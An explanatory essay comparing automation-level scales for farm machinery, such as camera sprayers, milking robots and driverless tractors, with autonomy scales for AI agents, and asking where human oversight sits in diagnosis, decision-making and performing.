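# Levels of automation on the farm and for AI agents: where human oversight should sit in diagnosis, decision-making and performing

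## Three phases of farm work and ten levels of automation

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, and it comes in degrees. To water a field, a farmer can open a valve, set a timer, or buy a system that measures the soil and irrigates with nobody present. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call these degrees levels of automation. Each level describes how much of a job the machine does and what it leaves to the human.

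The same question now arises for AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run commands or send messages. Anyone who deploys one must decide where a person should check its work. Two older schemes offer terms for describing that choice: one from agriculture that splits a job into phases, and one from undersea engineering that grades how much of a job the machine does. Neither was designed for AI agents, so how well they fit is an open question.

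### The farm cycle

*The State of Food and Agriculture 2022*, a report by the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), divides every farm operation into three phases. Diagnosis means finding out what state things are in and whether anything needs doing. Decision-making means choosing what to do, how much and when. Performing means carrying out the chosen action. Engineers often call diagnosis "sensing" and performing "actuation".

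To irrigate a crop, a grower first has to know whether the plants need water, then decides how much to give and when, and then waters them. Similarly, a livestock keeper has to know how healthy the animals are before choosing a dose of antibiotics and giving it. A person or a machine can do the work in each phase. Sensors can replace the grower's observations, a controller can turn sensor readings into a command, and an engine can replace muscle. The antibiotics example also shows why it is useful to separate the phases. If the herd is healthy, giving antibiotics is a mistake even when the dose is calculated and given correctly, and care in those two phases won't reveal it.

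FAO draws the phases as a cycle, because performing can produce new information. A harvester that maps the yield as it cuts supplies material for the next diagnosis. (So an error in that map comes back later as a wrong belief about the field.)

FAO defines agricultural automation as the use of machinery and equipment to improve the "diagnosis, decision-making or performing" of farm operations, making the work less of a drudgery, or better timed and perhaps more precise. Because of the "or", a technology that helps with any one phase qualifies. A tractor counts because it helps with performing, and so does a soil sensor that only informs the farmer. Other writers had reserved the term for mobile machines that navigate and make decisions on their own. FAO rejected that usage because it excludes stationary milking robots and sensors that only diagnose.

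Aviation researchers have tended to define automation more narrowly. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reports that the field came to widely accept Billings's 1991 definition of automation as a process that controls a task "without human intervention". Under that definition, a tractor with a driver is not automation. The broad definition is better for thinking about oversight, because the hard cases are those in which a human and a machine share the work.

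FAO also arranges farm technology in a historical sequence, with rough dates of introduction.

| Introduced | Technology | Diagnosis and decision-making | Performing |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10,000 BC | Manual tools | Humans | Humans with simple tools, such as a hoe |
| about 4000 BC | Animal traction | Humans | Animals supply the pull |
| 1910s | Motorized mechanization | Humans | Humans operate motorized machines |
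| 1980s | Digital equipment | Humans with digital tools | Motorized machines, now more precise |
| 2000s | Robotics with AI | Machines | Machines |

Only the last three rows count as automation in FAO's sense. The agency concedes that the categories overlap and that some of the robots in the last row were still under development in 2022, but the overall trend is clear enough. For some twelve thousand years, tools took over only physical work. Machines began to help with diagnosis and decision-making about four decades ago. In the last row, humans only "monitor and maintain."

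The three phases do not show how much of each phase is automated. A phone app that displays a moisture reading automates diagnosis but leaves nearly all the thinking to the farmer. A robot that measures moisture, interprets the reading and concludes that the north field is dry also automates diagnosis, but leaves the farmer none of that thinking.

### Ten levels, in two versions

The best-known scale for levels of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching depths where work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do varied jobs there alone. The practical solution was to divide each job between an operator at the surface and a computer, and the scale ranks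 the ways of dividing it.

Gawron reprints the revised wording that most people now quote, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). In plain terms, the levels are as follows.

1. The computer gives no help; the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
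4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and tells the human only if it chooses to.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the human.

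The numbers only rank the levels, because the steps between them differ greatly in size. Between levels 4 and 5, the machine gains the ability to act. Between levels 5 and 6, the effect of not responding changes. If the farmer is asleep, the irrigation doesn't run at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 upward, nobody can prevent the machine from acting, and the levels differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. Those differences still matter. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an entry in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' wiki, lists among Billings's design principles that automation should never act or fail silently. A designer who followed this principle would reject levels 9 and 10 and would want a good reason to use level 8.

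The 1978 original differs in substance from the 2000 wording in several places. At its level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. That suited seabed work, which people could not reach, so a machine always performed the task and only the decisions could be divided between human and computer. In the 2000 wording, level 1 is a human with no computer help. A later eight-level revision on PetroWiki keeps the older idea, with the human doing the whole task "except for actual operation by machine".

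With a tractor, the most common piece of automation on the farm, the driver diagnoses and decides, and the engine does the pulling. This is level 1 on the 1978 scale. It falls between the two lowest levels of the 2000 scale, because level 1 requires the human to do the acting as well and level 2 requires a computer that offers options.

Other changes are smaller. In the 1978 scale, the computer suggests one option at level 3, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not take. These two levels are hard to tell apart, and the revision narrows the options more clearly, from all to a few to one. At level 6, the original scale has the computer inform the human in plenty of time to stop the action, while the revision allows only a restricted time. That level covers both a grower who has a whole evening to object and one who has ten seconds, although the second has little chance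 to stop the action.

At level 10, the top of the scale, the 1978 version has the computer do the job if it decides the job should be done, and tell the human if it sees fit. In the 2000 version, the computer ignores the human. The new wording is crisper, but it drops the judgement about whether anything needs doing. In FAO's terms, that judgement belongs to diagnosis, and the old level 10 was the only level that touched on it.

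The ten levels remain in use. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes how the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets standards for ships, groups them into four bands. Level 1 is "manual", levels 2 to 5 are "smart", 6 and 7 are "semi-autonomy", and 8 to 10 are "autonomy". The bureau's main boundary, between levels 5 and 6, is where the human's consent stops being necessary.

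### Four stages in place of one ladder

The 2000 paper reworded the levels, but its main aim was to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was needed because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing an action. These match a simple model of the human mind, in which a person senses, perceives and holds things in memory, decides, and responds. A designer can give each function its own level of automation.

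The four stages fit onto the three farm phases with little trouble. Diagnosis covers two of them.

| Stage in the 2000 model | Farm phase | In irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Diagnosis | A probe measures soil moisture |
| Analysing information | Diagnosis | Software works out that the crop is short of water |
| Selecting a decision | Decision-making | The controller picks an amount and an hour |
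| Implementing an action | Performing | The valves open |

Diagnosis and decision-making overlap. FAO treats the question of whether any action is needed as part of diagnosis, but the conclusion that "the crop needs water" relies on a threshold that somebody chose. How dry is too dry depends on the price of water and on how much yield the grower is willing to risk. A machine that reports a need has therefore made part of the decision before the decision-making phase begins. The overlap is slight for soil moisture but larger when the diagnosis is a judgement such as "this animal is ill enough to treat".

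Because each phase has its own level, a single number can't describe a system. An automation profile instead lists the system's level in each phase. It can describe the tractor that did not fit on the 2000 ladder, which has a high level for performing and the lowest level for diagnosis and decision-making.

In 2019, for example, the certification agency Bureau Veritas published five degrees of ship automation. The National Academies reprint a table showing who does what at each degree, under four headings close to those of the 2000 model. At the first degree, the system gathers information and the human does the rest. At the second, the system also analyses the information. At the third, it also initiates actions, but the human keeps the authority to decide. At the fourth and fifth, the system does everything, so the entries are identical in all four columns. The two degrees differ in whether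 the system always informs the human or does so only in an emergency, much the same distinction that separates levels 7 to 10 of the older scale.

On these ships, machines take over gathering information first and the authority to decide last. On farms, they took over performing first, decades before diagnosis. No single scale of automation levels can describe both histories, which is the best practical argument for profiles.

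A profile is good for describing how work is divided between humans and machines, but a designer needs other evidence to judge whether that division is wise. Sheridan, who helped develop both versions of the scale, came to doubt that anyone could turn dividing the work into a science. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

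### Diagnosis needs its own grades

The ten levels are difficult to apply to every phase because they were not written to cover every phase. Their heading in Gawron's reprint refers to the automation of "decision and action selection", and the levels match it. Levels 2 to 4 concern options, 5 and 6 concern consent, and 7 to 10 concern notice after the fact. None of them covers where the assessment of the situation came from.

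The value of an approval depends largely on what the approver independently knows about the situation, which the ten levels do not record. At level 5, for example, an irrigation system does nothing until the grower approves. A grower who walked the field that morning can catch a broken probe, but a grower who has only read on a phone that the north field is dry cannot, even though both systems are at the same level.

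Diagnosis could be graded roughly by how much interpretation stands between the human and the raw evidence. At the lowest level, people look for themselves. Next comes an instrument that shows unprocessed readings, then software that highlights or ranks readings but keeps them all in view, then software that filters some out. Above that, the machine presents a conclusion with its evidence. At the highest level, it presents only the conclusion, or shows the human nothing and uses the conclusion in its own decision-making. The step to filtering deserves the most suspicion, because from there on the human cannot tell what is missing.

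Such a grading measures how much of the diagnosis the machine does, not whether the diagnosis is right. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives a way to separate the two by measuring the knowledge held by a person or a computer as a reduction in uncertainty. If a field could be in any of 16 states and we have no idea which, the uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. A model that gives one state a probability of 1 removes all of that uncertainty, so it has 4 bits of knowledge. A model that gives one state a probability of one half and two others a quarter each still has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so it has 2.5 bits of knowledge.

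That sum does not measure whether the beliefs are true. A system that is certain a flooded field is dry still scores the full 4 bits. Sheridan therefore added a second quantity, calibration, which is how closely the beliefs match the world or somebody else's beliefs. A human who receives only the machine's conclusion can see how definite it is, but can judge its calibration only by comparing it with information the machine did not supply.

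### What stays with the human

Oversight requires a person both to check what a machine concludes, chooses or does and to have the power to correct or stop it. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into six jobs: planning, teaching the machine by giving it commands, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Planning and teaching come before the farm cycle starts. Someone has to decide to grow a crop at a certain cost, and neither FAO's three phases nor the four stages of the 2000 model include setting that goal.

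People tend to do the later jobs badly, for two reasons that human-factors researchers have named. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against available evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a grower might water a visibly wet field because the controller recommended it, or overlook a blight that set off no alarm. The second is a loss of awareness. People who are "out of the loop" no longer take part in a task that a machine now runs, so they lose track of its state. When the machine fails, they notice late and take over poorly.

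Both problems mean that a human must stay involved. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) cites an observation by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people for "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". FAO similarly uses the phrase "monitor and maintain" for the age of robots, but specifies that the farmer monitors the sensors, which the machine also relies on for its diagnosis. The farmer can therefore tell whether the robot is running and whether its choice fits its readings, but must go out to the field to check the readings themselves. Avoiding that trip was a large part of the reason for buying the robot.

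## How much of each phase farm machines do

An automation profile describes a job rather than a machine. One tractor can pull a cultivator in the morning and spread fertiliser in the afternoon, and the two jobs need different diagnoses and decisions. The writer of a profile names the job and rates how much of each of the three phases the machine does while the job is running, as none, a little, most or all. It also helps to note what people do before the machine starts and what they look at after it finishes, because much of the human work on recent farm equipment has moved to those two moments.

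### The plain tractor and autosteer

When a plain tractor pulls a cultivator, the driver does all the diagnosis and decision-making. The tractor does most of the performing, but the driver still has to steer, and to lift the tool at the end of a row.

Autosteer uses satellite positioning to steer the machine. According to FAO, the computer in the most advanced versions does almost all the steering in the field, including the turn at the end of each row, but an operator typically must still sit in the seat in case something goes wrong. The machine does a little diagnosis when it calculates its own position and a little decision-making when it chooses each steering correction, but it does not assess the soil or the crop. The Western Producer reports that John Deere is bringing automatic turns to its 2026 sprayers, which lets operators concentrate on obstacles and on the boom, the long arm that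 carries the nozzles.

Humpal and Baillie (2022), in *Automation*, distinguish two kinds of machine perception: locative perception, which covers the machine's surroundings and its place in them, and task perception, which covers what the machine is doing and how well. By 2022, farmers could already combine autosteer, automatic row-end sequences and wireless links into a tractor able to run by itself. Manufacturers still built in checks that an operator was present, because the tractors could not detect obstacles and a person had to do that part of the diagnosis.

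### Two ways to vary a rate

Soil and crops vary within a field, so a uniform dose of fertiliser is too much in some places and too little in others. Variable-rate equipment changes the dose as it moves. FAO distinguishes between map-based and sensor-based equipment. With map-based equipment, a human analyst prepares a map of field conditions beforehand to guide the machine. With sensor-based equipment, a sensor, usually at the front, takes readings as the machine moves. An onboard computer uses an algorithm to convert the readings into application rates, and the equipment at the back applies the product.

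The performing is identical whether a spreader follows a prepared map or sets its rate live, since in both cases it crosses the crop and releases more fertiliser in some places than in others. The decision-making is very different. An analyst can spend days on the map, comparing soil tests with last year's yields and asking the farmer about a corner that floods. Anyone can look at the finished map before spreading begins and query a patch with three times its neighbours' rate. Nobody can check a live rate beforehand, because the machine sets it on reaching each spot and applies the fertiliser a moment later.

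If part of a wheat field is pale, a sensor-based algorithm that treats pale leaves as a sign of nitrogen shortage will raise the nitrogen rate there. If the real cause is waterlogging, an analyst who knows the field would draw a map that cuts the rate instead. But the map can't reflect anything that happened after the analyst drew it, while the sensor responds to the crop's current condition.

Even in a map-based job, an algorithm rather than a person may have set the rates. If farm software draws up the map and the grower approves it with a click, the job sits at level 5 of the ten-level scale. Whoever writes the profile therefore has to trace where each rate came from.

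Manufacturers now market the move from maps to live rates as a convenience. In a press release, John Deere (2026) promises "prescription-like application without the need to build prescriptions", where a prescription is a map of rates. The feature is part of See & Spray, the company's camera sprayer, and covers fungicides, growth regulators and the chemicals that dry a crop before harvest. It saves the farmer some office work, but that work was also when a person reviewed the rates.

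People still make some of the decisions. The cameras measure living biomass (the amount of green plant present), and the operator sets the limits. *Deere Introduces See & Spray Gen 2* (Miller, 2026) gives an example with markers at 40% and 90% biomass and a product approved for 10 to 20 gallons an acre. If the rate rises in a straight line between the markers, a patch at 65% gets 15 gallons an acre. For patches at or below 40%, the operator can choose to turn the spray off, to avoid spending more money on a poor crop, or to apply the maximum, to help the crop catch up. Both rules use the same camera reading, but which one is right depends on prices and on what the farmer hopes to get from the field, so a person still makes this choice.

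### Why nobody can approve each spray

See & Spray also kills weeds. Its cameras and software distinguish weeds from crop plants, and the nozzles spray only the weeds. This happens too quickly for an operator to approve each spray.

At 20 km/h, a sprayer moves about 5.6 metres a second and covers 1 metre in about 0.18 seconds. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a simple signal, and by then the sprayer has moved 1.4 metres. Real machines run at about this speed. Miller lists a maximum of 12 mph for the 2027 model with straight-down nozzles and 16 mph otherwise, which gives 0.19 and 0.14 seconds per metre.

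The width of the boom makes the problem much worse. One of the sprayers on John Deere's product page, *See & Spray Gen 2*, has a 36.6-metre boom. At 20 km/h, it covers about 200 square metres every second. If there were one weed in every 10 square metres, it would pass over about 20 weeds a second, or more than 70,000 an hour. If a person took two seconds to approve each one, an hour of spraying would need about 40 hours of approvals. For one person to keep up, the sprayer would have to slow to about half a kilometre an hour.

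No farmer would accept that, and the gains from working at full speed are large. John Deere reports that customers used See & Spray on more than 5 million acres in 2025 and cut their non-residual herbicide use by nearly half on average (High Plains Journal, *John Deere customers use See & Spray technology across 5 million acres*).

Each spray is therefore at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts and the human finds out afterwards or not at all. The machine works too fast for a person to consent or object to each spray, as they could at levels 5 and 6. A person has to oversee the whole pass instead, by setting the thresholds beforehand and checking the results afterwards.

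A person can control tens of thousands of sprays with a few minutes' thought by setting one threshold. But a wrong threshold repeats across the field an error that would waste only a little herbicide in a single spray. A careful operator can limit the damage by spraying one strip, climbing down to see which plants are wet, and adjusting the settings before doing the rest.

The sprayer produces maps of weed pressure and records of what it applied where, which the farmer can check afterwards. Josh Ladd, a marketing manager at the company, says in AgWeb's *John Deere Announces Updates to See & Spray* that weed data can show "if the intended outcome is being achieved". Checking afterwards works well for a missed weed, because the farmer can spray again, but badly for a crop plant that the software mistook for a weed, because the spraying can't be undone.

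The maps also come from the same cameras that guided the spraying. Deere has moved four of those cameras from the back of the sprayer to the front because dust behind the tyres interfered with them. If dust hides a weed, the nozzle stays shut and the weed is left off the map too. Checking a few rows on foot a week later is slower, but it does not depend on the cameras.

### A milking robot does two jobs

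In robotic milking, cows walk to the machine when they choose, and it does all the milking while sensors record data on each cow (*A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches*). The technology dates from the early 1990s and is now common. *Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* reports that robots make up 50–70% of newly installed milking systems in Germany.

A milking robot does nearly all the work in all three phases, and can do it at night with nobody in the barn. It identifies the cow, decides whether to milk her, and milks her. Veterinary Practice notes that robots turn away cows that have visited very recently.

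The farmer's role is to choose the settings, but the manufacturer, Lely, supplies standard values, such as a vacuum of 43 kilopascals and 60 pulsations a minute. Farmers can change these for the herd, a group or a single cow, though Lely recommends consulting its own adviser first. So some of the decisions that a profile would list as the human's were made by an engineer who has never seen the herd. The same is true of any machine that people run on its default settings.

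The robot's role is quite different in its second job, helping to look after udder health. It does much of the diagnosis, but a person examines the cow, decides on treatment and gives it. Lely's software lists cows that show warning signs, such as a rise in the milk's electrical conductivity together with a drop in yield, or milk of an abnormal colour. The farmer can adjust the thresholds and should check the list every morning and evening. In a survey by Bausewein, the most common way to assess a flagged cow, at 50%, was to examine the udder or the first milk with the senses. False alarms make this routine harder to keep up, and Bausewein concluded that some farmers could check the list and the cows more often.

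A single profile for "the milking robot" would average these two jobs and describe neither.

### Tractors with nobody in the cab

As John Deere's driverless tillage system shows, knowing that a tractor has no driver is little help in judging how much of the diagnosis it does. According to AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), the farmer drives into a field he has already mapped, sets the tool and leaves. The tractor uses sixteen cameras to detect obstacles. When it stops for one, the farmer can tell it by phone to go around. He can also change the speed or the tool settings by phone.

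The cameras now supply the locative perception for which operators had to stay in their seats in 2022. They do not detect whether the field needs tilling, and the farmer still chooses the depth. Reichenberger (2025) reports in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* that windblown debris can trigger the obstacle detection and halt the tractor, so farmers have redrawn their guidance lines to run with or against the wind. About 100 farms were using the system in November 2025, and people still had to drive the tractors from field to field.

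Rival kits divide the work in much the same way. PTx's OutRun, which farmers fit to tractors they already own, can plan and carry out a simple field task with little human input (Mark, 2026, *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless*). A person drives the field boundary once and selects a path plan (PTx, *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*). The tractor then works until it finishes or meets something it cannot handle. One farm had to send someone to reboot its tractor three or four times in 1,200 acres (AgWeb, *Solving the Labor Gap*). With Carbon Robotics' kit, a remote team handles stoppages (Vision Systems Design, *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*).

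Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky farmer with 2,000 acres of maize and soybeans, gives the fullest account of what people still do. In 2026 he became the first U.S. farmer to plant his entire crop with a driverless tractor, according to *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026). He woke the tractor's computer with a text message at about 5:30 in the morning. By six he had checked the cameras and started the tractor, which planted until around midnight.

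*Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) describes Pottinger's plans for the season, which leave plenty of work for people. He picks the planting hours, which vary greatly from day to day. In the morning, whoever comes in from the direction of the planter checks it, makes sure it has enough seed and refuels the tractor. Pottinger looks in at noon, the person closest to the tractor checks it at the end of the working day, and Pottinger does a last check from home at about eleven. He can change the seed rate and planting depth from a tablet. When an alert arrives, he decides whether to fix the problem remotely, let the planting continue, or send the tractor to a set place for inspection. The tractor also cannot reverse, so people fill in the corners, according to AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter*. At harvest, a driver still sits in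 the combine.

The tractor no longer has a driver, but Pottinger still makes nearly all the decisions about the crop. The machinery can take over some of those decisions when the same kind of tractor pulls a different tool. Evertiq's *Sabanto, Verdant Robotics integrate autonomous tractor operation* (July 2026) reported that tractors from Sabanto, which supplies Pottinger's control system, can now pull a sprayer that identifies individual plants and weeds and treats only those that need it. The machine decides whether to treat each plant, while the farmer makes earlier choices, such as what counts as a weed. According to No-Till Farmer, a new feature of the LaserWeeder, which kills weeds with lasers, lets farmers adapt its plant-recognition model to their own crops and weeds.

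These are the profiles side by side.

| Job | Diagnosis | Decision-making | Performing | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tractor, cultivating | None | None | Most | Judge the soil, choose the depth, steer |
| Tractor with autosteer, cultivating | A little: its own position | A little: steering corrections | Nearly all | Judge the soil, choose the depth, watch for obstacles |
| Spreading fertiliser from an analyst's map | A little: its own position | None: the analyst set the rates | Most | Prepare and review the map, drive |
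| Applying fertiliser or herbicide from live readings | Most | Most, within set limits | Most | Set thresholds, drive, inspect the results |
| Milking robot, milking | Nearly all | Most, within the settings | All | Choose the settings |
| Milking robot, udder health | Much: it lists suspect cows | None | None | Examine the cow, decide on treatment, treat |
| Driverless tractor, tilling or planting | A little: position, obstacles and faults | A little: route and stops | Nearly all | Choose the time, depth and rate, refill, answer alerts |
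| Driverless tractor with weeding sprayer | Most | Most, within set limits | Nearly all | Define the weeds, set limits, inspect the results |

### What the manufacturers' levels measure

Equipment makers have their own scale. The Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a North American trade group, published *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* in May 2025 to give its members a common language. "Non-road" covers farm and construction machines. The document sets out six levels and illustrates each with a sprayer.

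| Level | Name | Operator's part | Farm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | Does everything | Basic sprayer |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Runs the machine and most of its functions | Section control |
| 2 | Partial automation | Runs the machine and oversees its functions | Variable rates of several products |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Supervises actively, on board or remotely | Targeted spraying with autosteer |
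| 4 | Supervised autonomy | Supervises passively, on board or remotely | Autonomous spraying |
| 5 | Unsupervised autonomy | Need not supervise | Autonomous spraying with automatic reloading |

The scale is inspired by the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for cars, though AEM stresses that it did not copy them. Driving is a car's whole job, but in a field it only gets the tool to the right place, and the real job is what happens to the soil or the crop. A scale based on driving might therefore miss diagnosis and decision-making. Comparing machines that differ in those two phases is one way to check whether their level changes.

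A machine's AEM level often doesn't show how much of each phase the machine does. AEM puts variable-rate application of several products at level 2, whether the rates come from an analyst's map or a live algorithm. A driverless tractor that tills and one that identifies every weed both fit level 4 if somebody supervises passively. Removing the driver from a camera sprayer moves it from level 3 to level 4, although the software chooses each spray as before. In AEM's example, the step from level 4 to level 5 adds automatic refilling, which is part of performing.

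Some of AEM's wording concerns diagnosis and decisions. At level 3, the operator oversees the machine's "decision-making", and at level 4, the machine hands decisions to the operator when it meets an obstacle or reaches the limits of its abilities. Its "situational awareness" is partial at level 4 and full at level 5, but AEM uses that term mostly for obstacle detection, the kind of perception that locates things. The targeted sprayer at level 3 covers a metre in 0.18 seconds, so overseeing its decisions can't mean judging each spray.

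AEM also grades machines by the share of functions they manage, which is less than half at level 1 and more than half at level 2, but it gives no rule for counting functions. Choosing a herbicide dose and switching off a section of the boom presumably count as one function each, though a mistake in the dose could do far more harm. Wartgow (2025), in *Guidance Document Clears Up Ambiguity Around Non-Road Equipment Autonomy*, quotes Mike Gomes, who chairs AEM's farm technology group, describing section control as "a binary decision". This is a small decision, but the machine makes it at level 1.

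From level 3 upward, the levels differ mainly in how closely the operator, who may be on board or far away, has to watch the machine. This is useful for physical safety. Farm machines work inside boundaries with restricted access, and a regulator concerned about collisions needs to know whether anyone is watching. The levels are much less useful for judging whether the machine is treating the crop correctly.

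AEM adds that an operator can take control at any level. That protects against a machine that goes where it shouldn't, but it does little about a sprayer that drives perfectly while its software mistakes young crop plants for weeds, because nothing in the sprayer's movement would give the operator a reason to step in.

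## Describing an AI agent in the same terms, and where the description fails

Farm machines that diagnose and decide handle one narrow question, such as whether a plant is a weed. An AI agent can work in all three phases after a single sentence of instruction. Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an AI coding agent to find out why orders have dropped from 200 a day to 140 and to fix the problem. The agent reads the shop's logs and finds that about 20 card payments a day have failed since a recent update (diagnosis). It proposes to undo part of the update (decision-making). Then it edits the payment code and deploys it to the live site (performing).

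The repair works, but the failed payments account for only 20 of the 60 missing orders. An owner who checked only the code would find nothing wrong with it.

### One agent under three settings

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used the ten-level scale to sort software that helps people analyse data, and found only five of the levels in use. Systems that choose and carry out an action by themselves were less explored in that field, but coding agents that do this are now ordinary products.

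Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a documentation page for the AI company's coding agent Claude Code, describes settings close to the three compared here. In Manual mode, the agent stops and asks the human to approve the specific action (a permission prompt) before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores and writes a plan but cannot normally edit the code until the user approves. In this form of plan review, the user can accept, reject or rewrite the plan. A third mode skips nearly all prompts.

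The web-shop job has a different profile under each setting. The numbers refer to the ten-level scale, which does not cover diagnosis, so diagnosis has no number.

| Setting | Diagnosis | Decision-making | Performing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt for every action | Nearly all by the agent; the owner can refuse a look but does not interpret the findings | Level 5 for each step, but the owner may never see the repair as a whole | Level 5 |
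| Plan review | Nearly all by the agent; the owner sees a conclusion and some evidence | Level 5 for the whole repair, or lower if the owner rewrites it | Level 7 once the owner approves |
| No prompts | All by the agent, which uses its conclusion without showing it first | Level 7 if the agent always reports afterwards, 8 if the owner has to ask | Level 7 or 8 |

The diagnosis column hardly changes. Prompts give the owner much control over performing, but the mistake in this example is in the diagnosis. With prompts, the owner sees reasonable requests to open a log, edit a file and deploy. Plan review offers a better chance of catching the mistake. If the plan mentions 20 failed payments a day, an owner who knows that 60 orders are missing can ask about the other 40.

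The table also puts two very different kinds of consent at level 5, approving a permission prompt and approving a plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts concern routine commands, so attention alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, users are much more likely to change what the agent does when they review a plan than when they answer a permission prompt.

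The ten levels also don't describe an owner who watches the agent work and interrupts it. Level 6 gives the human a limited time to object to one action. An owner can stop a run of several hundred actions at any point, but only while watching it.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". It grades agents on five levels by what the user has to do, and names each level after the user's role.

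| User's role | What the user does | In the web shop | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The owner picks the logs; the agent summarises them and suggests code | 2 to 4, or 5 for a step the owner approves |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The owner rings the payment company while the agent searches the code | None |
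| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and direction while the agent leads | The agent asks which products matter most, then revises its plan | 5 for the plan, 7 between consultations |
| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent asks only for a password and for permission to deploy | 5 for those actions, 7 or 8 for the rest |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The owner finds a repaired site in the morning | 8 |

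The ten levels fit the collaborator least well because they divide one decision between a human and a computer, whereas collaborators work on separate tasks at the same time and pass them back and forth. A single job may then include work at both level 1 and level 7.

The consultant fits badly for another reason. At levels 2 to 4, the human picks from options the computer offers, whereas a consultant supplies preferences and the agent picks. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to write a report. It may ask a consultant what the report should achieve, but it asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already chosen. The consultant has far more influence because nobody has yet narrowed the choice.

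None of the five roles corresponds to level 6, at which the system acts unless a human objects, but other scales for agents include this arrangement. At the second of five steps in *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of agents, actions go ahead after a timeout unless a human intervenes. The observer can switch the agent off but cannot steer it, an arrangement that none of the ten levels describes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) borrows the five roles but lets its observer intervene, so two systems labelled "observer" can leave people with different powers.

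Even the role names can mislead, because different scales use the same name for different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several autonomy scales, including a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that describes the role of the AI. On that scale, a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a human calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the human when the agent is in charge of the work.

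Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, which is the most useful claim in their essay. A developer can give a very capable agent low autonomy by making it consult the user before each action, or let a weak agent run unattended on a simple task. However, their proposed test for autonomy partly contradicts this, because it measures the least help an agent needs, which is a fact about its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds more and more user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. The test would therefore give the web-shop agent the same level whether or not the owner had turned the prompts on.

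### What the agent can reach, and what it can undo

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, start from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for cars, which also inspired the farm-equipment scale. Their scale begins at A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task. At A.2 it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight.

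This scale focuses on the share of tasks the agent can do, while the five roles focus on the user, so it has the same counting problem as the farm-equipment levels. If reading each of 50 log files counts as a task and deploying counts as one more, an agent that needs permission only to deploy does 98% of the tasks by itself, even though deploying is the only task that reaches customers.

The "certain circumstances" of A.4 are also harder to specify for software. Engineers can restrict a driverless car to particular roads, speeds and weather, and can have it pull over when it leaves those limits. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which adapts the driving levels to company software, calls the transfer "not mechanical". It replaces the car's operating conditions with the domain in which a written policy is valid, and pulling over with rollback to a stable earlier state. Rollback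 works well for the shop's code, but it doesn't refund a customer whom the faulty version charged twice.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the size of the possible damage as a separate dimension, which they call efficacy. They score it from E.0 to E.5 by combining how much an agent can change with the kind of environment it works in. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in every environment. One that can make intermediate changes scores E.2 in a simulated environment, E.3 where humans have to carry out its suggestions, and E.4 in a physical environment. A live web shop fits none of these environments, because it is not a simulation, no human stands between the agent and the customers, and the agent touches no physical objects. Its consequences place it closest to the physical environment, but that is a judgement, since the definitions do not cover this case.

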